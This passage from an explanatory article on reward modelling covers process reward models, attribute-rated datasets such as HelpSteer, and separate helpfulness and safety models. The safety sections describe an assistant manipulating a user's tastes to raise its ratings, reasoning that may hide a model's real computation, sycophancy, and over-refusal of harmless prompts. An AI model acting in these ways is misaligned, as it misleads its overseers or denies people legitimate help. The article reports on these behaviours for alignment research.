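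For PRM800K, it hardly mattered whether a solution's score was the product or the minimum of its step scores, or whether neutral steps counted as good or bad. With neutral steps counted as good, using the product gave correct solutions to 78.2% of problems and using the minimum gave 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%, so the best and worst results were four problems apart.

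### Replacing the labellers

Step labels from people are expensive, especially for hard maths, so researchers soon looked for a way to produce them automatically. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they had a language model continue the solution from that point eight times and compared each final answer with the known one. A hard label marks the step as good if any continuation succeeds, while a soft label records the share that succeed.

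This gave them labels on about 440,000 solutions without human labellers. They used the resulting reward model to choose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its choices were correct on 47.0% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. They also used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, whose MATH score rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with a reward after each step. Training with a single reward at the end, from an outcome reward model, raised the score to 31.3%.

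The labels measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, which can differ from whether the step itself is correct. A model may notice and correct an arithmetic slip, or fail to finish a hard problem after a perfect start. If continuations from a step succeed 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 57%, whether the step is wrong but recoverable or right but hard to build on.

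In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), working on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared process reward models trained on labels from continuations, from a model judge and from people. They tested each model on best-of-8 selection across seven maths benchmarks and on ProcessBench, where the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

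| Source of step labels | Training examples | Correct answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for locating errors, despite being fewer, but gave no advantage in choosing answers. A simple majority vote over the same eight solutions scored 66.2%, ahead of all four reward models. Only the middle two rows use labels for the same solutions, so only the gap between them isolates the effect of the labels' source. The human-labelled solutions also came from a different model and covered different problems.

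Zhang and colleagues explain the split by noting that best-of-N selection gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so a reward model that spots the bad reasoning may score lower. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but bad reasoning, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. Several public process reward models also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models behave much like outcome reward models.

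The best way to combine the scores also depends on where the labels came from. A score learned from continuations already estimates whether the whole solution will succeed. In a correct solution to a hard problem, the scores might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, rising as less work remains. Their product is 0.14, which counts the early difficulty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for these reward models, but worse than either for models trained on verdicts from people or a model judge.

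Their solution was to keep only the examples in which the continuations and the model judge placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the data survived, and a reward model trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on a larger set filtered in the same way and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels. This suggests that filtered machine labels can replace human ones in maths, at least where the answer is known. However, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when asked to find the error, without training on step labels.

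### When the steps are searches

Benchmarks for judging steps have spread beyond maths. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists tests that cover logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. In many of them, the task is to find the first error in a solution. Researchers have begun to train process reward models for agents, which are models that act over several turns using tools such as search engines. DeepSeek, whose researchers helped write *Math-Shepherd*, later decided against using process reward models for its reasoning model R1.

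The first-error rule is less useful for agents, because one bad step needn't spoil the rest. An agent that searches for the wrong thing can try a better query. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) therefore labels every step that an agent takes while answering questions from Wikipedia. A step is bad unless it makes a verifiable contribution. A search must be specific, return something relevant or try a new approach after a failure. A thought must draw useful information from the retrieved documents or identify a definite gap. A thought that only restates the question is bad, although PRM800K's labellers could have called it neutral.

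QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, used this rubric to label 109,664 steps. To check the labels, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model from Anthropic, judge 500 of the steps by the same rubric. The figures below show how often the two models agreed with each other, not with people.

| Type of step | Steps compared | Agreement between the two models | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
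| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning alone | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The models agreed well on answers, which they could compare with the correct one, but only slightly better than chance on reasoning. Fifty steps give only a rough estimate, but the pattern makes sense, because whether a thought adds useful information depends on what the judge thinks was already obvious. In a separate check, the research team judged the steps of 50 trajectories and agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time. They don't break this figure down by type of step, so we can't tell whether people find an agent's reasoning any easier to judge. Steps of pure reasoning made up only 0.5% of the training data, so the disagreement probably did little harm in this system. It would matter more for agents that reason at length between actions.

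The step scores seem to have helped somewhat. Averaged over five benchmarks, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 34.5% of questions with step scores and 32.7% when training used final answers alone. The 34.5% came from the best of three weights the researchers tried for the step scores. A higher weight gave 31.4%, which is worse than using no step scores, and the highest gave 33.4%. This uneven pattern suggests that part of the gain is noise.

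It is clearer that process reward models made for maths don't transfer. When Zhang and colleagues' model chose among the agent's attempts, its choices got worse as the number of attempts rose, and were often worse than a majority vote. It had learned to check logic, but not whether the retrieved documents supported a claim, so it gave high scores to coherent but made-up claims.

### The safety argument for judging steps

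Lightman and colleagues consider process feedback inherently safer than outcome feedback, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and doesn't treat a good result as proof of good behaviour. It should also encourage reasoning that people can follow. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, which discourages developers from adopting them, but process feedback improved performance in Lightman and colleagues' experiments.

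Uesato and colleagues argue that rating each action separately removes one incentive for tampering, in which a system influences the source of its own feedback. Suppose an assistant talks to the same person for months and is trained to maximise their total satisfaction. It can gain by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, because every later rating rises and the nudge gets part of the credit. If someone instead rates each action on its own merits, the later ratings add nothing to the reward for the nudge. The assistant may still influence the person, but training no longer encourages it to do so for the sake of future ratings. Developers could also penalise tampering, but only when they detect it.

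This argument holds only if the judge ignores the outcome. Uesato and colleagues note that a person rating individual steps may defer to the outcome instead. Labels from sampled continuations always depend on it, because they score a step by its chance of leading to success. If success for an assistant meant satisfying the user, a manipulative step that reliably did so would score highly. Math-Shepherd uses sampled continuations, so it gives feedback at every step but doesn't protect against such manipulation. Automating the labels can therefore remove one of the main safety reasons for wanting them.

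Even a judge who ignores outcomes may reward reasoning that only looks right. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, which they consider a particular concern where a model might deceive. Process feedback could improve the explanation without changing the underlying reasoning. This worry is related to some developers' decision not to grade a model's hidden reasoning.

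Judges also miss errors. In one of Lightman and colleagues' problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with identical contents. The solution counted five favourable exchanges out of 30, one for each colour, but Bob would have two balls of the right colour to choose from. The correct probability is 1/3, not 1/6, yet the process reward model approved the step. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions filters out obvious errors and leaves subtle ones like this.

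There is little evidence on whether training against step scores makes the problem worse. When Uesato and colleagues used their process reward model for reinforcement learning, trace error was 3.8%, compared with 3.5% when they used it only to choose among solutions. The difference is well within the disagreement between labellers. But the training was brief, and people had to find the remaining errors, so neither figure would include flaws that people reliably missed. A model also has little to gain from a misleading step in maths, because wrong reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the choice of feedback to matter more where bad behaviour, such as manipulation, can raise a rating, but they didn't test this.

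## Scoring every answer on the same attributes

Most answers, such as emails and travel advice, have no steps to check. A developer who wants separate judgements of them can instead ask labellers to rate every answer on the same few attributes. The chipmaker NVIDIA has tried this in a series of public datasets called HelpSteer.

### Five ratings for each answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the first dataset, *HelpSteer*, by asking labellers to rate answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness in this dataset and its successor. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

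| Attribute | What labellers rated | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | – | – |
| Correctness | Whether it is free of mistakes and covers everything the prompt asked for | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | How sophisticated its language is | 0.24 | 0.18 |
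| Verbosity | How wordy it is | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Labellers made one broad judgement, helpfulness, and four narrower ones. Correctness combines accuracy and completeness, which Wu and colleagues treated separately. The rice answer that gave a safe storage time but skipped most of the question would get a single score for accuracy and completeness.

About 200 people in the United States rated the answers, after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Each answer had one labeller, who rated it without comparing it to others. Rating answers separately keeps the work manageable when a prompt has many of them, since ten answers need only ten sets of ratings, while comparing every pair would take 45 comparisons. The finished dataset has 37,120 rated answers.

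Wang and colleagues report that the four narrower attributes together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. But correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (its correlation with helpfulness, 0.8525, squared), so the other three add almost nothing to the prediction.

Developers can still use an attribute as a control even if it is a weak indicator of quality. The researchers used SteerLM, which trains a language model on answers tagged with their attribute scores so that users can request particular scores. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters.

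### How HelpSteer2 raised agreement

For the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five attributes but changed how they collected the ratings. They hired about 1,000 labellers, again in the United States. At least three rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each labeller rated both answers to a prompt, one after the other, which made it easier to score them consistently.

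The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 therefore counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | After clearer guidance and quality checks | After removing answers with wide disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
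| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Some of this improvement is probably real, because the team settled unclear cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is confusing. But they also removed labellers who often disagreed with others, kept only the three closest ratings for each answer, and dropped prompts on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In all, they discarded about half the ratings. The final kappa was therefore calculated on ratings selected for agreement, and two new labellers would probably agree less.

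The team acknowledges that filtering can also remove genuine differences in taste. They chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

Coherence has a low kappa partly because its ratings varied little. The average answer scored 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers get the same rating. The first dataset's answers came from a weaker model and averaged 3.30. As models improve, an attribute can stop separating good answers from bad ones.

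To train a reward model, the researchers added a layer that outputs five numbers to Meta's Llama 3 70B and minimised the squared difference between these numbers and the human ratings. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The model chose the better answer 88.8% of the time. The same model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's published preferences and 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer dataset. Both HelpSteer datasets use the same attributes and scale, so the 23-point gain from the first to the second must come from other changes, such as having several labellers per answer, stronger answers and more conversational prompts.

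Ratings for correctness and helpfulness had become strongly correlated, at 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly every answer is coherent, though a halo effect could produce the same pattern.

### Ratings against preferences

NVIDIA had also asked the HelpSteer2 labellers which answer they preferred. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used these choices to compare ratings and preferences on the same prompts and answers. After rating both answers, labellers said whether one was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They could not declare a tie but could say that neither answer was valid.

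Kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489, close to that of the first helpfulness ratings. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying votes, wide disagreements and pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The preferences also added some detail, because labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

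The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of feedback. The most successful way of using preferences weighted each pair by the strength of the preference:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A strong preference therefore has the same effect as several copies of a weak one.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench accuracy |
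|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |
| Written reasons followed by a choice | 88.1% |

With about 3,000 test pairs, chance can move a score by half a point or more, so ratings and preferences did about equally well once the training used the strength of each preference. Combining them was slightly better, and a further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1%, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

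Asking about four attributes in addition to helpfulness did not improve accuracy. Developers who use a single score also don't have to choose how to weight the attributes. But RewardBench only measures whether a model picks the better answer overall, not whether its scores show why that answer is better. Ratings also have a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every answer with a predicted helpfulness below 3. The best preference-based model gave scores from about −33 to 3, which don't allow a fixed cut-off like this.

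The next datasets contain other kinds of feedback. *HelpSteer3* (2025) has written feedback from more than 7,000 labellers in over 80 regions. Other labellers edited the answers to follow that feedback, and the data was used to train one model to write feedback and another to revise answers. It includes coding and multilingual tasks, which HelpSteer2 had excluded because its labellers lacked the skills to judge them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) again contains preferences, also across a range of tasks and languages.

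*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) also uses the five HelpSteer2 ratings. It sets different combinations of scores as targets and tests how well models can match them, which would not be possible with a single helpfulness score.

### Setting the weights from the prompt

A reward model with several scores needs weights to combine them, and the right weights depend on the prompt. Safety matters more for a question about mixing cleaning products than for one about fractions. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights separately for each prompt.

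Wang and colleagues started from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, which represents a prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. ArmoRM computes 19 scores from this list. Each score comes from a separate output, called a head, that takes a weighted sum of the numbers. They fitted the heads to ratings from eight datasets, after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. No answer had all 19 ratings, so training ignored the missing ones.

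The next step corrects for length. Most heads gave higher scores to wordier answers, so the researchers subtracted part of the verbosity score from each one:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity

They chose λ for each head so that, across a large reference dataset, its corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity. In an invented example with λ = 0.4, a wordy answer scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.50 for verbosity, and a brief one scores 0.70 and 0.20. Subtracting λ times verbosity from helpfulness gives 0.60 for the wordy answer and 0.62 for the brief one, so the brief answer now ranks higher. However, the correction penalises useful detail as well as padding.

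Finally, a small neural network called a gating network takes the prompt as its only input and outputs 19 weights. None is negative, and they add up to 1. The final score is

R = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w₁₉ × r₁₉

where each w is a weight and each r is a corrected score. The researchers trained the gating network on roughly a million preference pairs using the Bradley-Terry loss, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. People or models therefore defined the attributes through ratings, and ordinary preferences determined how much each one counted.

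ArmoRM scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench that includes some older test sets, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model scored 89.3 with about 40 times as many parameters. ArmoRM's result is strong for a small model, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of separate heads. A fairer baseline would be a single-score model trained on the same million pairs.

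### Whether a head measures what its name says

Wang and colleagues say that people should be able to see why ArmoRM gives an answer a high score. That depends on whether each head measures the attribute it is named after, but they tested only the final score. One independent 2026 analysis, posted online without peer review, tested the heads separately.

The analysis first checked whether a simple classifier could use the model's internal numbers to predict if a head's score would be above or below its median. The classifier was right 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the head, which the analysis took as a sign that the model had learned something real for each head. But a head's score is already a weighted sum of those same numbers, so a simple classifier was almost bound to succeed. The test shows that the score can be recovered, but not whether a "safety" score measures safety.

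The second test used 800 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Only the readability head favoured the preferred answer more than 65% of the time. The helpfulness head favoured it 43% of the time and the safety head 52%. Some of the choices in this data were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, so a good helpfulness head could often favour the rejected answer, for instance when that answer complied with a dangerous request. A head can therefore match overall preferences poorly and still measure the attribute it is named after.

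A better test uses pairs that differ mainly in the named attribute. On such pairs from HelpSteer2, the verbosity head was right 95% of the time and the complexity head 86%, though there were only 35 complexity pairs. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time and the safety head 71%. So the verbosity and complexity heads seem to measure roughly the attributes they are named after, but the helpfulness score is harder to distinguish from the other scores.

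The analysis also has a serious flaw. It reports results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, which are not among the 19 objectives Wang and colleagues list. Some of its figures, including those for safety, may therefore belong to different heads from the ones named. The verbosity and complexity results suggest that at least those two heads were correctly identified.

This mistake is easy to make because a head is just a numbered output, and its name appears only in the documentation. Even a correct name can be misleading. For example, ArmoRM has one helpfulness head fitted to HelpSteer's human ratings and another to GPT-4's ratings, and the researchers kept them separate because the judges had followed different instructions. Anyone who relies on a head for safety should first test it on examples that vary the attribute it is supposed to measure.

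### Asking a language model for the scores

ArmoRM needed large sets of ratings, which a model judge can supply without human labellers. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used a language model to score answers on 13 features, including factuality, readability and whether the answer was too long. They then fitted weights for these features to human preferences with logistic regression, and used the result as a reward model. Sharma and colleagues used a similar regression to explain people's choices.

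This reward model learns only 14 weights from the preferences, one for each feature and one for length, which makes it hard to overfit. When the researchers trained two copies on different halves of the data, the copies gave similar scores even to answers selected as the best of 256. The scores from two ordinary reward models differed much more.

Go and colleagues also picked the best of 16 answers with each reward model and had Claude 2 compare the choice with a random answer. On Anthropic's data, the choice won 74% of the time when Flan-T5, a small open model, scored the features, and 59% of the time with an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5. On questions from online forums, the figures were 58% and 56%, a gap well within the margin of error. No people judged the results, so the advantage might partly reflect biases that language models share.

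In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate reward model for each of about a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. GPT-3.5 generated each model's training data by comparing pairs of answers on that model's principle alone. Williams then combined the models' scores in a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human preferences.

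Crowd-workers preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way to one trained with a single reward model on general AI feedback. Williams also tried several other ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, but found no clear difference between them.

Only sycophancy received a negative weight, which Williams interprets as a sign that people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A developer can change that weight without collecting new feedback. Removing the sycophancy score slightly reduced accuracy on the preference data, as one would expect if people had preferred flattering answers.

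Both methods rely on the model judge applying each principle as its author intended. Each feature has a description in words, so people can check this by rating some of the same answers.

### Directions without names

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find attributes in ordinary preference data without naming them in advance. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models. For each pair of answers, the method subtracts the rejected answer's embedding (the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text) from the chosen answer's. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

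In an invented example where embeddings have two numbers (real ones have thousands), four pairs give the differences (4, 2), (−4, −2), (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The first two lie along the direction (2, 1), and the others along (1, −2), which is at right angles to it. PCA finds (2, 1) first because it accounts for 80% of the variance, and then (1, −2) with the other 20%.

Each direction becomes a head that scores an answer by a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. An answer with the embedding (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 on the first head and 1×3 − 2×1 = 1 on the second, before rescaling. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so each direction and its opposite are both candidates.

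To adapt to a new user, the method gives more weight to heads that predict a few of the user's own choices:

weight of a head = e^(−its loss) / sum of e^(−loss) over all heads

If the user makes one choice, with a difference of (1, −2), the first head scores both answers equally and has a loss of 0.69. The second head scores the chosen answer higher and has a loss of 0.10. The heads' weights become 36% and 64%.

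Human choices have little influence on the directions PCA finds. If a labeller had made the opposite choice in the first pair, the difference would be (−4, −2) instead of (4, 2), which lies on the same line through the origin. Choices affect PCA only through the average difference, which it subtracts at the start. PCA mainly finds how answers differ, whether or not people care about those differences, and the method then uses people's preferences to set the weights.

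Luo and colleagues tested this on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour. They used each quality to represent a user, and gave the method five example choices before it predicted the rest.

| Heads | Accuracy with a 2-billion-parameter model | Accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head, no adaptation | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads (better of two types) | 84.8% | 87.5% |
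| 100 heads from PCA | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The PCA heads did best, but random directions gave over two-thirds of the gain with the smaller model and about a third with the larger. Much of the benefit therefore comes from fitting weights to the user's choices, which was not done for the single head.

The researchers matched each quality to whichever of the top 100 heads did best on it. In the smaller model, one head came first for humour and joint first for user-friendliness, so giving it more weight for someone who likes jokes could change other things about the answers too. With 100 heads to choose from, some of the matches may also be luck.

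When an attribute has a human definition, as correctness does, two labellers can rate an answer for it, compare their ratings and find that the reward model's score is wrong. They can't do this for a direction that has no agreed meaning, and a developer has no principled way to decide how much that direction should count. Luo and colleagues did not examine every head by hand, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences. Comparing a head's scores with human ratings would help to establish what it measures, but would require the detailed labels that the method is meant to avoid.

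## Judging helpfulness and safety separately

In the HelpSteer data, the more correct answer was nearly always the more helpful one, but helpfulness and safety can conflict. When someone asks for something dangerous, the most helpful answer may also be the most harmful, and a labeller who must pick one answer as better has to decide how much each quality counts.

### Why careful labellers disagree

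Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. Answer A gives working instructions and answer B refuses. Two labellers read both carefully and give them identical scores out of 5.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Average with equal weights | Average with 40% on helpfulness, 60% on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Answer B | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The first labeller weights the two qualities equally and picks A. The second cares slightly more about safety and picks B. Answer A wins whenever helpfulness gets more than 43% of the weight, so a small difference in weighting can change which answer a labeller picks. With one vote each way, a reward model learns to score the two answers equally, even though they are very different.

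If the developer asks which answer is more helpful and which is safer, the labellers agree both times, and the developer chooses the weights.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta was early to separate helpfulness from safety on a large scale. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its open chat models, reports 1,418,091 human comparisons across both qualities, which Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. In one experiment on the effect of safety data, Meta used about 900,000 helpfulness examples and 100,000 safety examples.

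Labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and rated how much better it was. For helpfulness, they judged how well each answer met the request. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, such as by role play or a false premise, and chose the safer answer under separate guidelines. The two datasets therefore came from different kinds of prompt, rather than from two judgements of the same pair of answers.

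In the safety work, Meta also had labellers mark each answer as safe or unsafe. In 18% of pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded pairs in which the labeller chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer answers. Some of those choices may have been mistakes, but others may have come from labellers who were still weighing helpfulness.

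Meta trained two reward models, one mainly on helpfulness data and the other mainly on safety data, and tested each on both kinds. The table shows how often each model picked the answer the labeller chose. Clear pairs are those in which the labeller called the chosen answer "significantly better".

| Reward model | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs |
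|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

The safety model did only slightly better than guessing on helpfulness. The helpfulness model nearly matched the safety model on safety, probably in part because its training data included many safety comparisons. Meta argues that the task would be harder for a single reward model, which would also have to tell dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all the data, so it can't show how much the split helped.

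The safety model picked correctly 94.3% of the time when one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9% of the time when both were safe. Meta had improved the model's detection of unsafe answers by adding a term to the loss that trained it to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. At a cut-off of 0.5, this raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Both models' scores run from 0 to 1, and a simple rule decided which one counted:

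reward = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The rest were judged on safety only if their prompts were tagged. For example, a detailed account of how fraudsters set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, so its reward would be 0.21 on a tagged prompt and 0.98 on an untagged one.

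A refusal to help a car dealer cheat customers scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. On a tagged prompt it would earn the full 0.95, which leaves the model little incentive to offer the user anything more. As Meta added safety data to training, average helpfulness scores held steady, but the model wrongly refused more harmless requests. These refusals occurred on about 0.05% of ordinary prompts but were much more common on 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

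### Two rankings of the same answers

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety on the same answers. They took their labelling procedure from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same group at Peking University.

In BeaverTails, labellers first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as financial crime and self-harm, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They see the safety labels while they rank and can flag any that look wrong. For harmlessness, every safe answer must rank above every harmful one. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm, so clear instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful.

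BeaverTails contains 333,963 safety labels on about 100,000 distinct answers, and 361,903 comparisons for each quality.

Early discussions with the labelling team showed that labellers might struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness as "artificially decoupled" qualities, so Dai and colleagues wrote two guides. One explained the harm categories with examples, and the other explained how ranking for helpfulness differs from ranking for harmlessness. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. They earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least 1.98 times the local average.

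A quality team reviewed each batch of labels, and the researchers then checked at least 10% of it. A batch passed only if the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. The quality team collected labellers' questions and discussed them with the researchers, sometimes daily.

To test whether separate questions helped, Dai and colleagues also asked labellers for a single overall preference between answers from the first round of training. For the kappas below, chance agreement is set at 50% for comparisons and is estimated from label frequencies for the safe-or-unsafe label.

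| Judgement | Agreement between labellers | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, *Safe RLHF* | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| More helpful answer, *Safe RLHF* | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Safer answer, *Safe RLHF* | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| More helpful answer, *BeaverTails* | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| Safer answer, *BeaverTails* | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Safe or unsafe, *BeaverTails* | 81.7% | 0.63 |

The first three rows show the improvement expected from the locked-car example. But labellers agreed about as much on the separate comparisons in BeaverTails as on the overall preference in *Safe RLHF*. This suggests that separating the questions doesn't guarantee high agreement, though it doesn't refute the improvement, because the two datasets contain different answers. Labellers agreed much more on whether an answer was safe than on which of two answers was safer.

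Dai and colleagues also report that they agreed with labellers at least 90% of the time on separate judgements but less than 80% of the time on a single preference. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because batches had to reach 90% agreement to be accepted.

### Putting a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way, and a separate cost model on the safety judgements. A higher cost means a more harmful answer. The cost model's loss for a pair of answers is

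loss = −log sigmoid(c₁ − c₂) − log sigmoid(s₁ × c₁) − log sigmoid(s₂ × c₂)

Here c₁ is the cost of the answer ranked more harmful and c₂ is the cost of the other. Each s is +1 if labellers marked that answer harmful and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which sets no fixed zero. The other two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. Zero then marks the boundary of safety, and the researchers can set a meaningful limit on cost:

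maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ L

Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. A set of answers with a low average can still include serious failures. If nine answers have a cost of −4 and the tenth has a cost of +6, the average is −3, which would satisfy the strictest limit they used.

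To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as an adjustable price on harm. The language model learns to maximise

average reward − λ × (average cost − L)

and training repeatedly updates the price:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − L)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. In the third round, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and L was −3. If the average cost were −1, which is above the limit, λ would rise to about 1.08 and harm would count for more. If the average cost were −5, λ would fall to about 0.92 and leave more room for helpfulness. In an ordinary weighted sum, λ would stay fixed.

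The researchers applied the whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest version with new prompts and added the successful attacks to the training set.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Reward model's accuracy on pairs | Cost model's accuracy on pairs | Cost model's accuracy on safe or harmful | Main change in the language model |
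|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.1% | 74.5% | 95.6% | Costs fell |
| 2 | −3 | 75.7% | 76.1% | 84.5% | Harmful answers became rarer |
| 3 | −3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 85.9% | Rewards rose while most answers stayed harmless |

The cost model became less accurate at separating safe from harmful answers after the first round, perhaps because the new attacks made the cases harder. On the test prompts, the share of answers labellers marked harmful still fell from 53.1% for Alpaca-7B to 2.5% after three rounds, though the high starting rate left a lot of room to improve. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which imply win rates of about 89% and 80%.

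Ordinary RLHF on the single preferences also made the model more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less, according to GPT-4's evaluations. The two methods differed in both their labels and their training objective, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from asking separate questions.

Later work keeps the two scores but changes how the limit applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to multimodal models.

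### OpenAI's safe-completions

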